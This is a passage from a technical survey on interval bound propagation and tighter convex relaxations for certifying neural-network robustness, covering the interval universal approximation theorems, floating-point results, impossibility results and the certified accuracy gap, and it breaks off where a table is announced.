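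For the first formula, IBP computes 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1], which is exact. For the second, it computes 1 − [0, 3/2] + [0, 1/2] = [−1/2, 3/2], and the outer ReLU turns this into [0, 3/2]. The second network subtracts too much and adds some of it back, and IBP does not account for this kind of cancellation.

Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as one likes.

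### One network for every box

Let f be a continuous function with one output on a closed and bounded set, and let δ > 0 be the allowed error. By the theorem, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP returns for the network on B.

A single network has to satisfy this for every box, from single points to boxes that span the whole set. At a single point, IBP returns the network's value, so the right-hand inclusion becomes |n(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ, which is the classical universal approximation theorem. The left-hand inclusion then follows because IBP is sound. Its interval must contain the network's value at the point where f is smallest, and that value is at most l + δ. The same reasoning applies to the maximum. The difficult part of the theorem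 is the right-hand inclusion, which limits how wide the interval can be.

This theorem covers all continuous functions, while the density theorems for norm-constrained networks cover only Lipschitz functions. For example, it covers √x on [0, 1], which is not Lipschitz because it is infinitely steep at zero. The theorem extends to functions with several outputs, with one network for each output, and to any convex relaxation whose bounds are never looser than those of IBP.

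Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* why the usual way of approximating a function f does not work with interval arithmetic. The usual method places a small bump at every point of a grid, multiplies each bump by the value of f there, and adds them up. For example, the constant function 1 on [0, 1] is the sum of eleven overlapping triangular bumps of height 1, centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. On the box [0, 1], each bump takes all values from 0 to 1, so interval addition returns [0, 11] even with exact bounds for every bump. A finer grid loosens this bound further, even though it approximates most functions more closely.

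### Cutting the target into slices

Baader and colleagues avoid this by dividing the range of f as well as its domain. They cut the range into N slices of height δ/2, at the levels ξ₀ < ξ₁ < … < ξ_N, where ξ₀ is the minimum of f and ξ_N its maximum. The part of f in slice k is

- 0 where f(x) is below ξ_k
- f(x) − ξ_k where f(x) lies between ξ_k and ξ_{k+1}
- δ/2 where f(x) is above ξ_{k+1}.

The parts and ξ₀ sum to f. The construction replaces each part with (δ/2)·n_k, where n_k is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds stay within [0, 1]. An error in one part can therefore change the final bounds by at most δ/2.

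Each n_k has to give exact answers on boxes where f is clearly above or clearly below the slice:

- If f ≥ ξ_{k+1} + δ/2 on all of B, IBP must return [1, 1].
- If f ≤ ξ_k − δ/2 on all of B, IBP must return [0, 0].

On all other boxes, any interval inside [0, 1] is acceptable.

Baader and colleagues use the function f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] as their example. It falls from 2 at x = −2 to −2 at x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1 and falls again to −2 at x = 2. Splitting this range of values into five slices of height 0.8 gives δ = 1.6. The table lists the requirements for each slice and the intervals that IBP returns on two boxes.

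| Slice | Must be [1, 1] if | Must be [0, 0] if | On [−1, 1] | On [0.5, 0.6] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to −1.2 | f ≥ −0.4 | never | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| −1.2 to −0.4 | f ≥ 0.4 | f ≤ −2 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | f ≥ 1.2 | f ≤ −1.2 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | f ≥ 2 | f ≤ −0.4 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| 1.2 to 2 | never | f ≤ 0.4 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

On the box [−1, 1] the total is −2 + 0.8·[0, 4] = [−2, 1.2], while the true range of f is [−2, 2]. The upper bound is too low by 0.8, which the theorem allows because it is less than δ. IBP is still sound, because its interval contains every value the network takes on the box. The bound is low because the network only approximates f and stays well below 2 at x = 1. On [0.5, 0.6] IBP returns the single value 0.4, while f lies between about 1.38 and 1.58. The network is a crude staircase because δ is so large, and more slices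 would make the steps smaller.

### A bump for each rectangle

Baader and colleagues next choose a grid with spacing 1/M, where M is a whole number such that f changes by at most δ/2 between any two points whose coordinates all differ by at most 1/M. Such an M exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is uniformly continuous. In the example, the slope of f is never steeper than 9, so f changes by at most 0.75 over a distance of 1/12, and M = 12 is large enough.

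Every rectangle with its corners on the grid can have a bump, a small ReLU network that equals 1 on the rectangle and drops to 0 before the next grid line. The bump is the minimum of 2m quantities, two for each of the m inputs, followed by a ReLU. If the rectangle extends from a to b in some coordinate x, its two quantities are

min(1, Mℓ(x − a) + 1) and min(1, Mℓ(b − x) + 1).

Both equal 1 when x is between a and b, and one of them falls steeply once x leaves the interval. ℓ controls the steepness. Cutting off a value at 1, which Baader and colleagues call clipping, takes one ReLU neuron: min(1, t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t). IBP computes exact bounds for clipping because t appears only once.

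It does not handle minima exactly. The network for the minimum of two numbers is

min(s, t) = ½·[ReLU(s + t) − ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)],

where s and t appear four times each. If both lie in [0, 1], IBP returns [−1, 1] for the minimum instead of [0, 1]. The final ReLU of the bump removes the negative part, so a lower bound that is too low does no harm.

A box far from the rectangle has to give exactly [0, 0], so the upper bound must not be too high. Suppose one quantity is at most d on the box, while the other is only known to be at most 1. Their minimum is at most d, but IBP may return an upper bound as high as (1 + d)/2. Each further minimum halves the distance between the bound and 1 again. Baader and colleagues therefore make d very negative by setting ℓ = 2^(⌈log₂ 2m⌉ + 1). One grid line away from the rectangle, one of the quantities is then at most 1 − ℓ, and the upper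 bound is still at most 0 after all the halvings.

ℓ is 4 for a single input and 4,096 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the target is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, M is about 2/δ, and a bump multiplied by the slice height δ/2 has a slope of about ℓ. The network can therefore be thousands of times as steep as the function it approximates. A certificate based on the network's Lipschitz constant would be nearly useless, even though the network's interval bounds are almost exact.

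### Why the errors do not add up

The network for slice k contains a bump for each grid rectangle that tightly encloses some box on which f ≥ ξ_{k+1} + δ/2. It adds up these bumps and clips the sum at 1:

n_k(x) = min(1, sum of the bumps).

The rectangles have to come in all sizes. If there were bumps only for single grid cells, a box that overlaps two cells would get [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], and clipping would leave [0, 1], even if f were far above the slice on the whole box. With larger rectangles, every box on which f is high enough lies inside at least one of them, and that rectangle's bump contributes exactly [1, 1]. The other bumps contribute nothing negative, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping returns [1, 1].

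In the example, the slice from −0.4 to 0.4 has 108 intervals, six of which contain the whole box [0.6, 1.4]. On this box, IBP gives a lower bound of 6 and an upper bound of about 100 for the sum of the bumps. Both bounds are above 1, so clipping the sum at 1 removes the uncertainty.

Now take a box on which f ≤ ξ_k − δ/2. By the choice of the grid, f is at least ξ_{k+1} on every rectangle in the slice, and at least ξ_k up to one grid line outside it. The box therefore lies outside all these regions, so every bump gives [0, 0] on it, and so does their sum.

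It remains to add the slices:

n(x) = ξ₀ + (δ/2)·(n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … + n_{N−1}(x)).

At most three slices can contribute error to the lower bound, however many slices there are. Suppose the minimum l of f on a box lies in slice p. Slices two or more below p return exactly [1, 1]. Slices two or more above p have a lower bound of exactly 0, because their networks equal 0 at the point where f reaches l. Only the lower bounds of slices p − 1, p and p + 1 can be inexact. Their exact values would be 1, some fraction and 0 respectively, so the total can be too low only because of slices p − 1 and p, and too high only because of slices p and p + 1. Either way, the error is at most two slice heights, which is δ.

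The same holds at the maximum. Baader and colleagues therefore write that only four slices can lose precision, two at the minimum and two at the maximum. The slices in between correctly return [0, 1], because f takes every value in them on the box.

### Counting the rectangles

A grid rectangle is determined by a lower and an upper grid line in each coordinate. With M cells per side there are about M²/2 such pairs, so in m dimensions there are about

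(M²/2)^m

rectangles. For a function on the unit cube that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, an error of δ = 0.1 requires M = 20 and up to 20 slices. Each slice can then have about 40,000 rectangles with two inputs and about 10²³ with ten. The MaxMin construction with one pyramid per grid point needs 121 pyramids and about 10¹⁰ pyramids for the same error. The exponent is twice as large here because the construction has a bump for every rectangle, while the other has a pyramid for every grid point.

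This number is the size of one construction, not a lower bound for all networks with tight interval bounds. For example, a single linear layer computes x₁ + … + x_m, and IBP bounds it exactly because each input appears only once, but the slicing construction would still use exponentially many rectangles.

Many of the rectangles are also redundant. If one rectangle of a slice lies inside another, the smaller one's bump can be removed, since the larger rectangle contains all the same boxes. In the example, two of the 108 intervals are enough: [5/12, 3/2] and [−2, −11/6]. In higher dimensions, the region where f is high can have a complicated shape, and covering all the boxes inside it may still take a huge number of rectangles.

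Baader and colleagues left the required network size and the difficulty of finding the network to future work. Wang and colleagues later proved that no efficient method can construct such networks in general, under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

### Other activation functions

Wang and colleagues named the property interval universal approximation and extended the theorem to a large class of activations, which they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and approaches two different finite limits on the far left and far right, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does. The sigmoid and tanh satisfy the first condition. ReLU grows without limit, but

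ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x))

is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula works for softplus and ELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU.

Compressing a squashable function horizontally turns it into an approximate step. For example, the sigmoid σ(100x) is below 0.01 for x ≤ −0.05 and above 0.99 for x ≥ 0.05. The difference of two such steps, one at each end of an interval, is close to 1 inside the interval and close to 0 outside it.

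For a rectangle in m dimensions, Wang and colleagues add up the m one-dimensional indicators instead of taking minima, then pass the sum through another step to test whether it is close to m. If a box lies outside the rectangle in even one coordinate, that coordinate's indicator is near 0 and the others are at most 1, so the sum is at most about m − 1. IBP can establish this without repeated averaging, which simplifies the proof. The networks are also smaller, because a ReLU bump needs 4m + 2 neurons instead of 10m − 3 (3,138 instead of 7,837 for 784 inputs), but the number of bumps is still exponential.

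Smooth activations are harder to handle because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so each bump is slightly wrong everywhere and the errors add up. Wang and colleagues make the steps steep enough that each bump's error is less than 1/(4N), where N is the number of rectangles. They also use slices of height δ/3 instead of δ/2, which leaves room for the remaining error.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) use "squashable" differently in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, to describe activations that can approximate both the identity and a step function with one neuron per layer. They prove that the minimum width for universal approximation with such activations is the largest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs, and 2. Their theorem concerns the average error over individual inputs, so it does not imply that narrow networks can have tight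 interval bounds.

### From a robust classifier to a certifiable one

Interval universal approximation has a direct consequence for classification. Let f be a continuous function that assigns an input to one class if f(x) < 0.5 and to the other if f(x) ≥ 0.5. Suppose that f is robust at a finite set of inputs, meaning that the class it assigns is constant within ℓ∞ distance ε of each input, and that f never equals 0.5 in these neighbourhoods. Wang and colleagues proved that, for every squashable activation, there is a network that classifies these inputs as f does and that IBP can prove robust at radius ε around each of them.

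To prove this, let γ be the smallest distance between f and 0.5 over all the neighbourhoods. The interval theorem gives a network with an error δ smaller than γ. For example, if f is always at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, then γ = 0.2. With δ = 0.1, IBP returns a lower bound of at least 0.6 in the first case and an upper bound of at most 0.4 in the second, so neither interval contains 0.5.

The assumptions ensure that γ is positive. A finite set of inputs has finitely many closed neighbourhoods, and a continuous function that avoids 0.5 on them stays some distance from it. Wang and colleagues state the result for any set of inputs, but γ can be zero for an infinite set, because the values of f can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 across its neighbourhoods. Requiring the set to be closed rules this out.

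With more than two classes, approximating the scores well does not guarantee that IBP can prove robustness. Suppose the scores of two classes are t + 0.5 and t, where t varies from 0 to 2 within a neighbourhood. The first class always has the higher score, but the two scores have overlapping ranges, [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2], so IBP could not prove robustness even if its bounds on each score were exact.

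The solution is to approximate different scores that lead to the same decisions. Wang and colleagues keep the highest score and set all others to zero. The resulting scores jump wherever two classes tie, although the paper states that they are continuous. The proof works if each score is instead replaced by its lead over the highest other score, or by zero if it has no lead, because these scores are continuous. In the example they are 0.5 and 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so a network with an error below 0.25 can be certified.

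Baader and colleagues conclude that for any ordinary network with satisfactory accuracy and robustness, there is another that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify wherever a complete verifier could certify the first. If training does not find such a network, the networks considered were too small or the optimiser failed. The argument assumes that the first network is robust, however. If a network classifies 95% of the test images correctly but changes its answer after a tiny perturbation, no network with the same behaviour can be certified as robust, because a sound method cannot prove a false claim.

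### Networks that compute with rounding

All these proofs assume exact real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) study the theorem in this setting in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*.

Several steps of the earlier constructions fail in floating-point arithmetic. For inputs 1 and 10⁻⁸, the network for the minimum of two numbers returns ½·(1 − 1) = 0 instead of 10⁻⁸, because both 1 + 10⁻⁸ and 1 − 10⁻⁸ round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The very steep functions used by Wang and colleagues can also require weights larger than the largest floating-point number.

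Sums can fail as well. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in machine learning, has eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. If a network adds up 784 ones, one for each pixel in the correct range, the sum stops at 256, and the network cannot use it to check whether all 784 conditions hold.

Rounding can also invalidate certificates in practice. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), cited by Hwang and colleagues, showed that a network proved robust over the real numbers can still be vulnerable when a computer runs it.

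A version of the theorem still holds for floating-point networks, and it is stronger than the original. Hwang and colleagues proved that for any function of d inputs, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network for which IBP returns exactly the minimum and maximum of the function, rounded to floating-point values, on every box in [−1, 1]^d. The result covers the usual 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats and correctly rounded versions of most common activations, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh.

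Exact bounds are possible because floating-point arithmetic has only finitely many inputs. Bfloat16, for example, has about 32,500 numbers between −1 and 1. Over the real numbers, a continuous network needs some space to rise from 0 to 1, and boxes that end within this space get imprecise bounds, so some error is unavoidable even for certain simple piecewise linear functions. In floating-point arithmetic, the whole rise can happen between two neighbouring numbers, where no box can end.

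The construction again uses slices, but they are as thin as possible, with one for each floating-point value the function can take. Suppose for simplicity that the function is never negative. For each positive value z, a network indicates whether the function is at least z. Given a box, IBP returns exactly

- [1, 1] if the function is at least z on the whole box
- [0, 0] if it is below z on the whole box
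- [0, 1] otherwise.

The final layer multiplies each indicator by the gap between z and the next lower value, then sums the products. Because no slice is uncertain, the lower bounds add up to the exact minimum and the upper bounds to the exact maximum. Hwang and colleagues choose the weights so that every partial sum rounds to the correct floating-point number.

Rounding also replaces some of the clipping. To test whether an input belongs to a set, the network adds one term for each box inside the set. There can be very many boxes, but the sum does not overflow if the terms are small enough. It stops growing once another term is too small to change the rounded result, just as the sum of ones stops at 256.

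### Rounding as an activation function

The theorem holds even for the identity activation, σ(x) = x. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions (a linear function plus a constant), however many layers it has. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the network nonlinear.

Adding 8,388,608 (2²³) to a number x between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it would return x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the addition rounds x to a whole number because the numbers just above 2²³ are spaced 1 apart. The result is 0 for x ≤ 0.5 and 1 for x > 0.5, so two additions compute an exact step function. IBP with the same rounding gives exact bounds for this function, such as [0, 0] on the interval [0, 0.4].

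Hwang and colleagues use this case to show that a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no loops or branches, can replace any program that always halts, takes finite floating-point numbers and returns finite or infinite ones. The replacement also has exact interval bounds.

Conversely, an activation that is constant over the entire range of floating-point numbers and rises only beyond it is squashable, so the theorem for real numbers applies. On a computer, though, the activation always returns the same value, so networks that use it can approximate very little.

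For classifiers, the floating-point theorem needs fewer assumptions than the real-number version. Hwang and colleagues proved that if a classifier is robust at a set of floating-point inputs for a given ℓ∞ radius, then some floating-point network makes the same predictions at those inputs, and IBP can prove that network robust there at the same radius. The classifier does not have to be continuous or keep its scores away from a threshold. The result follows from giving the predicted class a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0, then applying the theorem to each score. In every neighbourhood where the classifier is robust, IBP returns exactly [1, 1] for the predicted class and [0, 0] for the rest.

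These guarantees depend on how sums are ordered and rounded. Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Hwang and colleagues fix the order of every sum, and their version of IBP rounds in the same way as the network. The proof does not apply to software that rearranges the sums, because that software runs a different network.

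Hwang and colleagues implemented their construction in Python, but it is too large to use on images. A single bfloat16 input has about 500 million intervals with endpoints between −1 and 1. With 784 inputs, the number of boxes is about 500 million raised to the 784th power.

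## Functions that interval arithmetic can never bound exactly

The existence theorem for IBP allows a small error on every box, and over the real numbers that error cannot always be zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for some very simple tasks, IBP cannot certify everything that is true of a robust classifier with any ReLU network.

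### Three points on a line

The task is to classify three points. The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and 0 has the label +1. A network with one output classifies an input by the sign of that output.

Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius r around them do not overlap when r < 1. A classifier can therefore be robust at all three points for every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| is one such classifier, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside.

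Mirman and colleagues proved that there is no ReLU network that IBP can certify at all three points for every radius below 1. The result holds for any width and depth, and for residual and convolutional networks.

The obvious network for 1 − |x| falls well short:

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

On the box [−r, r], both ReLU terms lie in [0, r]. At least one of them is zero at every input, but IBP allows both to equal r at once, so it returns [1 − 2r, 1]. This lower bound is positive only for r < 0.5, while the true minimum, 1 − r, is positive for every r < 1. Other networks give a positive lower bound for r closer to 1, but by the theorem no single network does so for every r < 1.

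### Why a repeated value causes the failure

Suppose IBP could certify some network at all three points for every radius below 1. The output would be negative between −3 and −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative between 1 and 3. ReLU networks are continuous, so the output would be zero at −1 and 1.

The main step of the proof shows that if a ReLU network has the same value at two points, IBP's output interval contains that value on some box strictly between them. Here, the value is 0 and the box is some [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1. Some box around 0 with radius below 1 contains [a, b], and enlarging a box never shrinks IBP's output interval. Its output interval therefore also contains 0, so IBP fails to certify the point 0 at that radius, which contradicts the assumption.

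Mirman and colleagues prove this step by going through the network one operation at a time. For the points −1 and 1, the argument can follow the two values that each neuron takes at these points. On a box [−t, t] with t just below 1, IBP's interval for every neuron contains the midpoint of its two values and almost everything between them:

1. **Input.** The two values are −1 and 1, and the interval is [−t, t].
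2. **Weighted sums.** IBP lets the terms of a sum vary independently, so its interval is at least as wide as it would be if they moved together. If the changes in the terms cancel, the two values of the sum are equal, but the interval still contains them because the midpoints of the terms add up to the midpoint of the sum.
3. **ReLU.** If both values are positive, ReLU leaves them alone, and if both are negative, it sends them and everything between them to 0. If they are −3 and 1, they become 0 and 1, and the interval runs from 0 to almost 1, provided that t is close enough to 1.

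A network has finitely many neurons, so some t below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them. At the output both values are 0, so their midpoint is 0 and IBP's interval contains it.

The cancellation in the second step loses precision for the same reason that IBP returns [−1, 1] for x − x. A network that folds the input line, sending two different inputs to the same output, must merge them somewhere, and IBP cannot bound the merged result exactly.

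### Which functions have exact bounds

The abstract of the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), describes the result too broadly, as one about non-invertible functions, which take the same value at more than one input. IBP bounds some of these functions exactly, including x₁ + x₂ and ReLU(x), which sends every negative number to 0.

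For functions of one variable, whether IBP can give exact bounds depends on whether the function changes direction. If a continuous function rises and later falls, it has the same value at two points and is higher everywhere between them. The argument above then gives a box on which IBP's lower bound is too low. If the function falls and later rises, IBP's upper bound is too high on some box.

Piecewise linear functions that never change direction do have networks with exact bounds, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They build them from steps of the form

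s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)),

which equal 0 up to a, rise in a straight line to 1 at b, and stay there. IBP bounds a step exactly because x appears only once. A non-decreasing function is a constant plus positive multiples of such steps. On any box, all of them are lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds loses nothing.

### Each radius has its own network

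The impossibility theorem seems to contradict the existence theorem, but the two concern different demands. Take f(x) = 1 − |x| on [−3, 3] and a radius of 1 − η, for some small η > 0:

- Around the point 0, the box is [−1 + η, 1 − η], and the minimum of f is η.
- Around the point 2, the box is [1 + η, 3 − η], and the maximum of f is −η. The box around −2 is its mirror image.

The existence theorem guarantees a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within some δ < η of the true bounds on every box. Its lower bound around 0 is at least η − δ > 0, and its upper bounds around −2 and 2 are at most −η + δ < 0, so IBP certifies all three points at radius 1 − η. For a radius of 0.99, an error below 0.01 is enough.

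Each radius below 1 is thus attained by some network, but no single network attains them all. Reducing η requires a new network, which also fails at some radius even closer to 1.

These networks do not need the huge slicing construction behind the existence theorem. Two hidden neurons are enough for the three points:

g(x) = c − ReLU(x − 1 + c) − ReLU(−x − 1 + c), with 0 < c ≤ 1.

With c = 1, this is again the network for 1 − |x|. With a smaller c, the graph has a flat top of height c, and both neurons are off for every x between −1 + c and 1 − c. On a wider box [−r, r], each neuron reaches at most r − 1 + c, so the lower bound from IBP is 2 − 2r − c, which is positive for every r below 1 − c/2. The outer points cause no difficulty at any radius below 1, so the limit on r is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.95 for c = 0.1 and 0.995 for c = 0.01.

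The network does not grow as its certified radius approaches 1, but its score at the middle point shrinks to c while its steepest slope stays at 1. Multiplying the output by 1/c restores the score to 1 but raises the steepest slope to 1/c.

The impossibility result also depends on real arithmetic, because the proof relies on the output passing through zero. Hwang and colleagues proved that floating-point networks can have exact bounds on every box, so the result does not hold for them. If the three points are scaled to fit between −1 and 1, IBP can certify such a network at every representable radius below the limit.

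A Lipschitz certificate avoids the problem even with real numbers. A MaxMin network whose weight matrices all have ℓ∞ norm 1 can represent 1 − |x| exactly. Its score is 1 or −1 at the three points, so the certificate covers every radius below 1.

appliedAI's *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* draws a similar contrast with networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons. If the data are suitably separated, a shallow network with one such neuron per training example can reach 100% robust accuracy. The article adds that IBP, by the theorem of Mirman and colleagues, cannot achieve perfect certified robustness. For the three points, that is true only of the demand for every radius below 1. At any one of those radii, the two-neuron network achieves it.

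### One hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues proved a second theorem, in which a fixed radius is already too much. It concerns networks with one hidden layer and the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1, +1, −1. The network must output exactly the label at each point, and IBP must prove that the sign stays the same within a radius α of each point, where 0 < α ≤ 1. No network with one hidden ReLU layer can do this for

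⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more points, however wide the layer is. At α = 0.5 this rules out 9 points, and at α = 0.1 it rules out 25.

Without the demand for a proof, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points. Mirman and colleagues put a tent around each point x_i, multiplied by its label:

½·ReLU(x − x_i + 2) − ReLU(x − x_i) + ½·ReLU(x − x_i − 2).

Each tent has height 1 at x_i and returns to zero at the neighbouring points. The sum is a zigzag with the right sign at every distance below 1, so the network is robust at every such radius.

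To the right of a tent, all three of its neurons are active and their slopes of ½, −1 and ½ cancel, so the tent is exactly zero. IBP adds the absolute slopes instead, so it returns [−2α, 2α] on a box of radius α. At the last of 25 points, with α = 0.1, 23 tents lie entirely to the left. They widen IBP's bounds by 4.6 on each side, although the true output stays between −1 and −0.9.

Every network with one hidden layer accumulates imprecision in this way. A simple count shows how much, for k points with outputs of exactly ±1:

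1. Between neighbouring points the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope is at least 1 somewhere in one gap and at most −1 somewhere in the next. The kinks in between must change the slope by at least 2.
2. From the second point to the second-to-last there are k − 3 gaps, so the slope changes there add up to at least 2(k − 4).
3. Each kink comes from a neuron that stays on all the way to the right or all the way to the left. At the first or the last point, the neurons that are on therefore have absolute slopes adding up to at least k − 4.
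4. On a box of radius α around that point, IBP widens the output by at least α(k − 4) in both directions. The output at the point is 1 or −1, so IBP cannot prove its sign once α(k − 4) ≥ 1.

This count is a little stronger than the published bound. At α = 0.5 it already rules out six points.

The theorem depends on the outputs being exactly ±1, because it compares an uncertainty that grows with the number of points to an output that does not grow. If only the signs matter, the outputs of a network with one hidden layer can grow too. For example, with α = 0.1, the outputs can be −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, constant on each box and joined by straight ramps in the gaps. Each ramp takes two neurons and leaves an uncertainty of one ninth of its height on every later box. The ramps before the output ±2^j have a total height below 3·2^j, so the uncertainty is less than a third of the output. IBP can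 therefore certify any number of points at this radius. Such a network is hardly practical, since the last output for 25 points is about −34 million.

A second hidden layer removes the difficulty without large outputs. Each gap between boxes contains one of the steps s(x), which starts rising after one box ends and finishes before the next begins. Each step is therefore exactly 0 or 1 on every box, and IBP computes this without error because the outer ReLU cuts off whatever the inner one adds to the right of the step. Starting from −1 and alternately adding and subtracting twice each successive step gives the exact label on every box. This takes 2(k − 1) hidden neurons for k points, or 16 for the nine points on which a single hidden layer fails at α = 0.5.

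Neither theorem gives a lower bound on the size of deeper networks. The three-point theorem rules out networks of every size if they must work for all radii, but it sets no minimum size if they must work for only one radius below 1. The second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the size needed for its alternating points grows only linearly with the number of points. The impossibility proofs do not show that image classifiers need anything close to the exponential number of bumps used in the known general constructions.

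### The accuracy gap

Mirman and colleagues present their results as "explaining the provable training gap", meaning the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best certified accuracy at the time, 60.5%, and the best ordinary accuracy, above 95%. They argue that the existence theorem does not explain this gap and even contradicts it, whereas their own theorems show that IBP cannot certify classifiers for non-trivial datasets.

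The existence theorem does not contradict the gap, since a suitable network may exist but be too large to build or too hard to find. The impossibility theorems concern requirements that nobody imposes in practice. A benchmark counts the images certified at one fixed radius, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The three-point theorem would matter if a network had to be certified at every radius up to the point where the neighbourhoods of different classes touch. The other theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, and those used for CIFAR-10 are deeper.

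Standard accuracy and certified accuracy also measure different things. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy is usually not robust, so part of the gap would remain even if every true statement about robustness were easy to prove. For the radius 8/255, Baader and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best certified accuracy was 32.04%, while the best robustness measured by attacks was above 50%. The limits of IBP could explain at most the gap between these two figures, and the remaining gap to 95% needs another explanation.

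Evidence from other activations supports the same conclusion. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to bounded activations that never decrease, but not to activations such as the absolute value. With the absolute value, a single hidden neuron computes 1 − |x|, and IBP returns exactly [1 − r, 1] on [−r, r], so it certifies the three points at every radius below 1. If the impossibility results were the main cause of the gap, such activations should help. In their preliminary experiments, these activations made neither training nor certification easier. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, so they are only weak evidence against its explanation.

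The final certificate also need not come from IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes complete verifiers based on branch-and-bound, which split a problem into cases until bounds that are quick to compute settle each one. Such a verifier can certify a network on which plain IBP fails, so a limit on IBP is not automatically a limit on certified accuracy. It could still affect certified accuracy indirectly through training, because IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). These methods favour networks that IBP can bound well. Such networks may be less accurate than other robust networks of the same size, but the theorems do not establish whether they are.

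In a 2023 paper with Müller and Mao, Baader and Vechev, two of the three researchers who proved the impossibility theorems, still called the accuracy gap "poorly understood" and asked whether relaxations tighter than IBP have similar limits.

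## What tighter convex relaxations can and cannot express

Convex relaxations that keep linear relations between neurons can bound |x| exactly, which IBP cannot do with any ReLU network. They have limits of their own, and a limit on a relaxation can mean three different things:

- The bounds are inexact for one particular network, while another network for the same function may have exact bounds.
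- The bounds are inexact for every network that computes the function exactly.
- The bounds are far from exact for every network that approximates the function.

Interval universal approximation implies that every continuous function on a closed and bounded set can be approximated as closely as desired by networks for which IBP gives nearly exact bounds. The same holds for every relaxation at least as tight as IBP, so the limits in this section concern either particular networks or networks that compute a function exactly.

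### Four ways to bound one neuron

Take a single neuron y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. Its graph is flat up to x = 0 and then rises to 1. Each relaxation replaces the graph with a convex region that contains it:

| Relaxation | Constraints on x and y | Area of the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 2 |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | 0 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 1 | x ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 |
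| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1/2 |

For an input interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the sloping upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). If the input can have only one sign, the neuron is stable. ReLU is then linear on the box, so DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation treat it exactly.

DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. It substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. This substitution is exact for weighted sums, so for x between −1 and 1 it computes x − x as 0, while IBP returns [−2, 2].

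DeepPoly's weakness is that it must pick a single lower line. With slope 1, it allows y = −1 at the left end, which even IBP excludes. Practical verifiers choose the slope separately for each neuron, and current ones can optimise it over all values from 0 to 1, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines. Its region is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation that handles each neuron separately can be tighter. Salman and colleagues found in 2019 that even this relaxation left a substantial gap on many networks. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

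Multi-neuron relaxations get past it by constraining several neurons of a layer together. With only one neuron and one input they have nothing to add to the triangle, but two neurons are enough to show the difference. Consider

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where the two terms are separate neurons c and d. The output is always 0. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each neuron any value from 0 to 1/2, so it allows c = 1/2 and d = 0, and its output bounds are [−1/2, 1/2]. IBP and both versions of DeepPoly return [−1, 1]. A multi-neuron relaxation takes the convex hull of all the points (x, c, d) that can occur. Every one of them satisfies c = d, so the hull does too, and the bounds are exactly [0, 0].

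### Functions of one variable

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues ask which piecewise linear functions ReLU networks can express with a precise analysis. The network must compute the function exactly, and the convex relaxation must return the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box.

In the table, "yes" means every function in the class has such a network, and "no" means at least one function does not. The results for convex functions also hold for concave ones.

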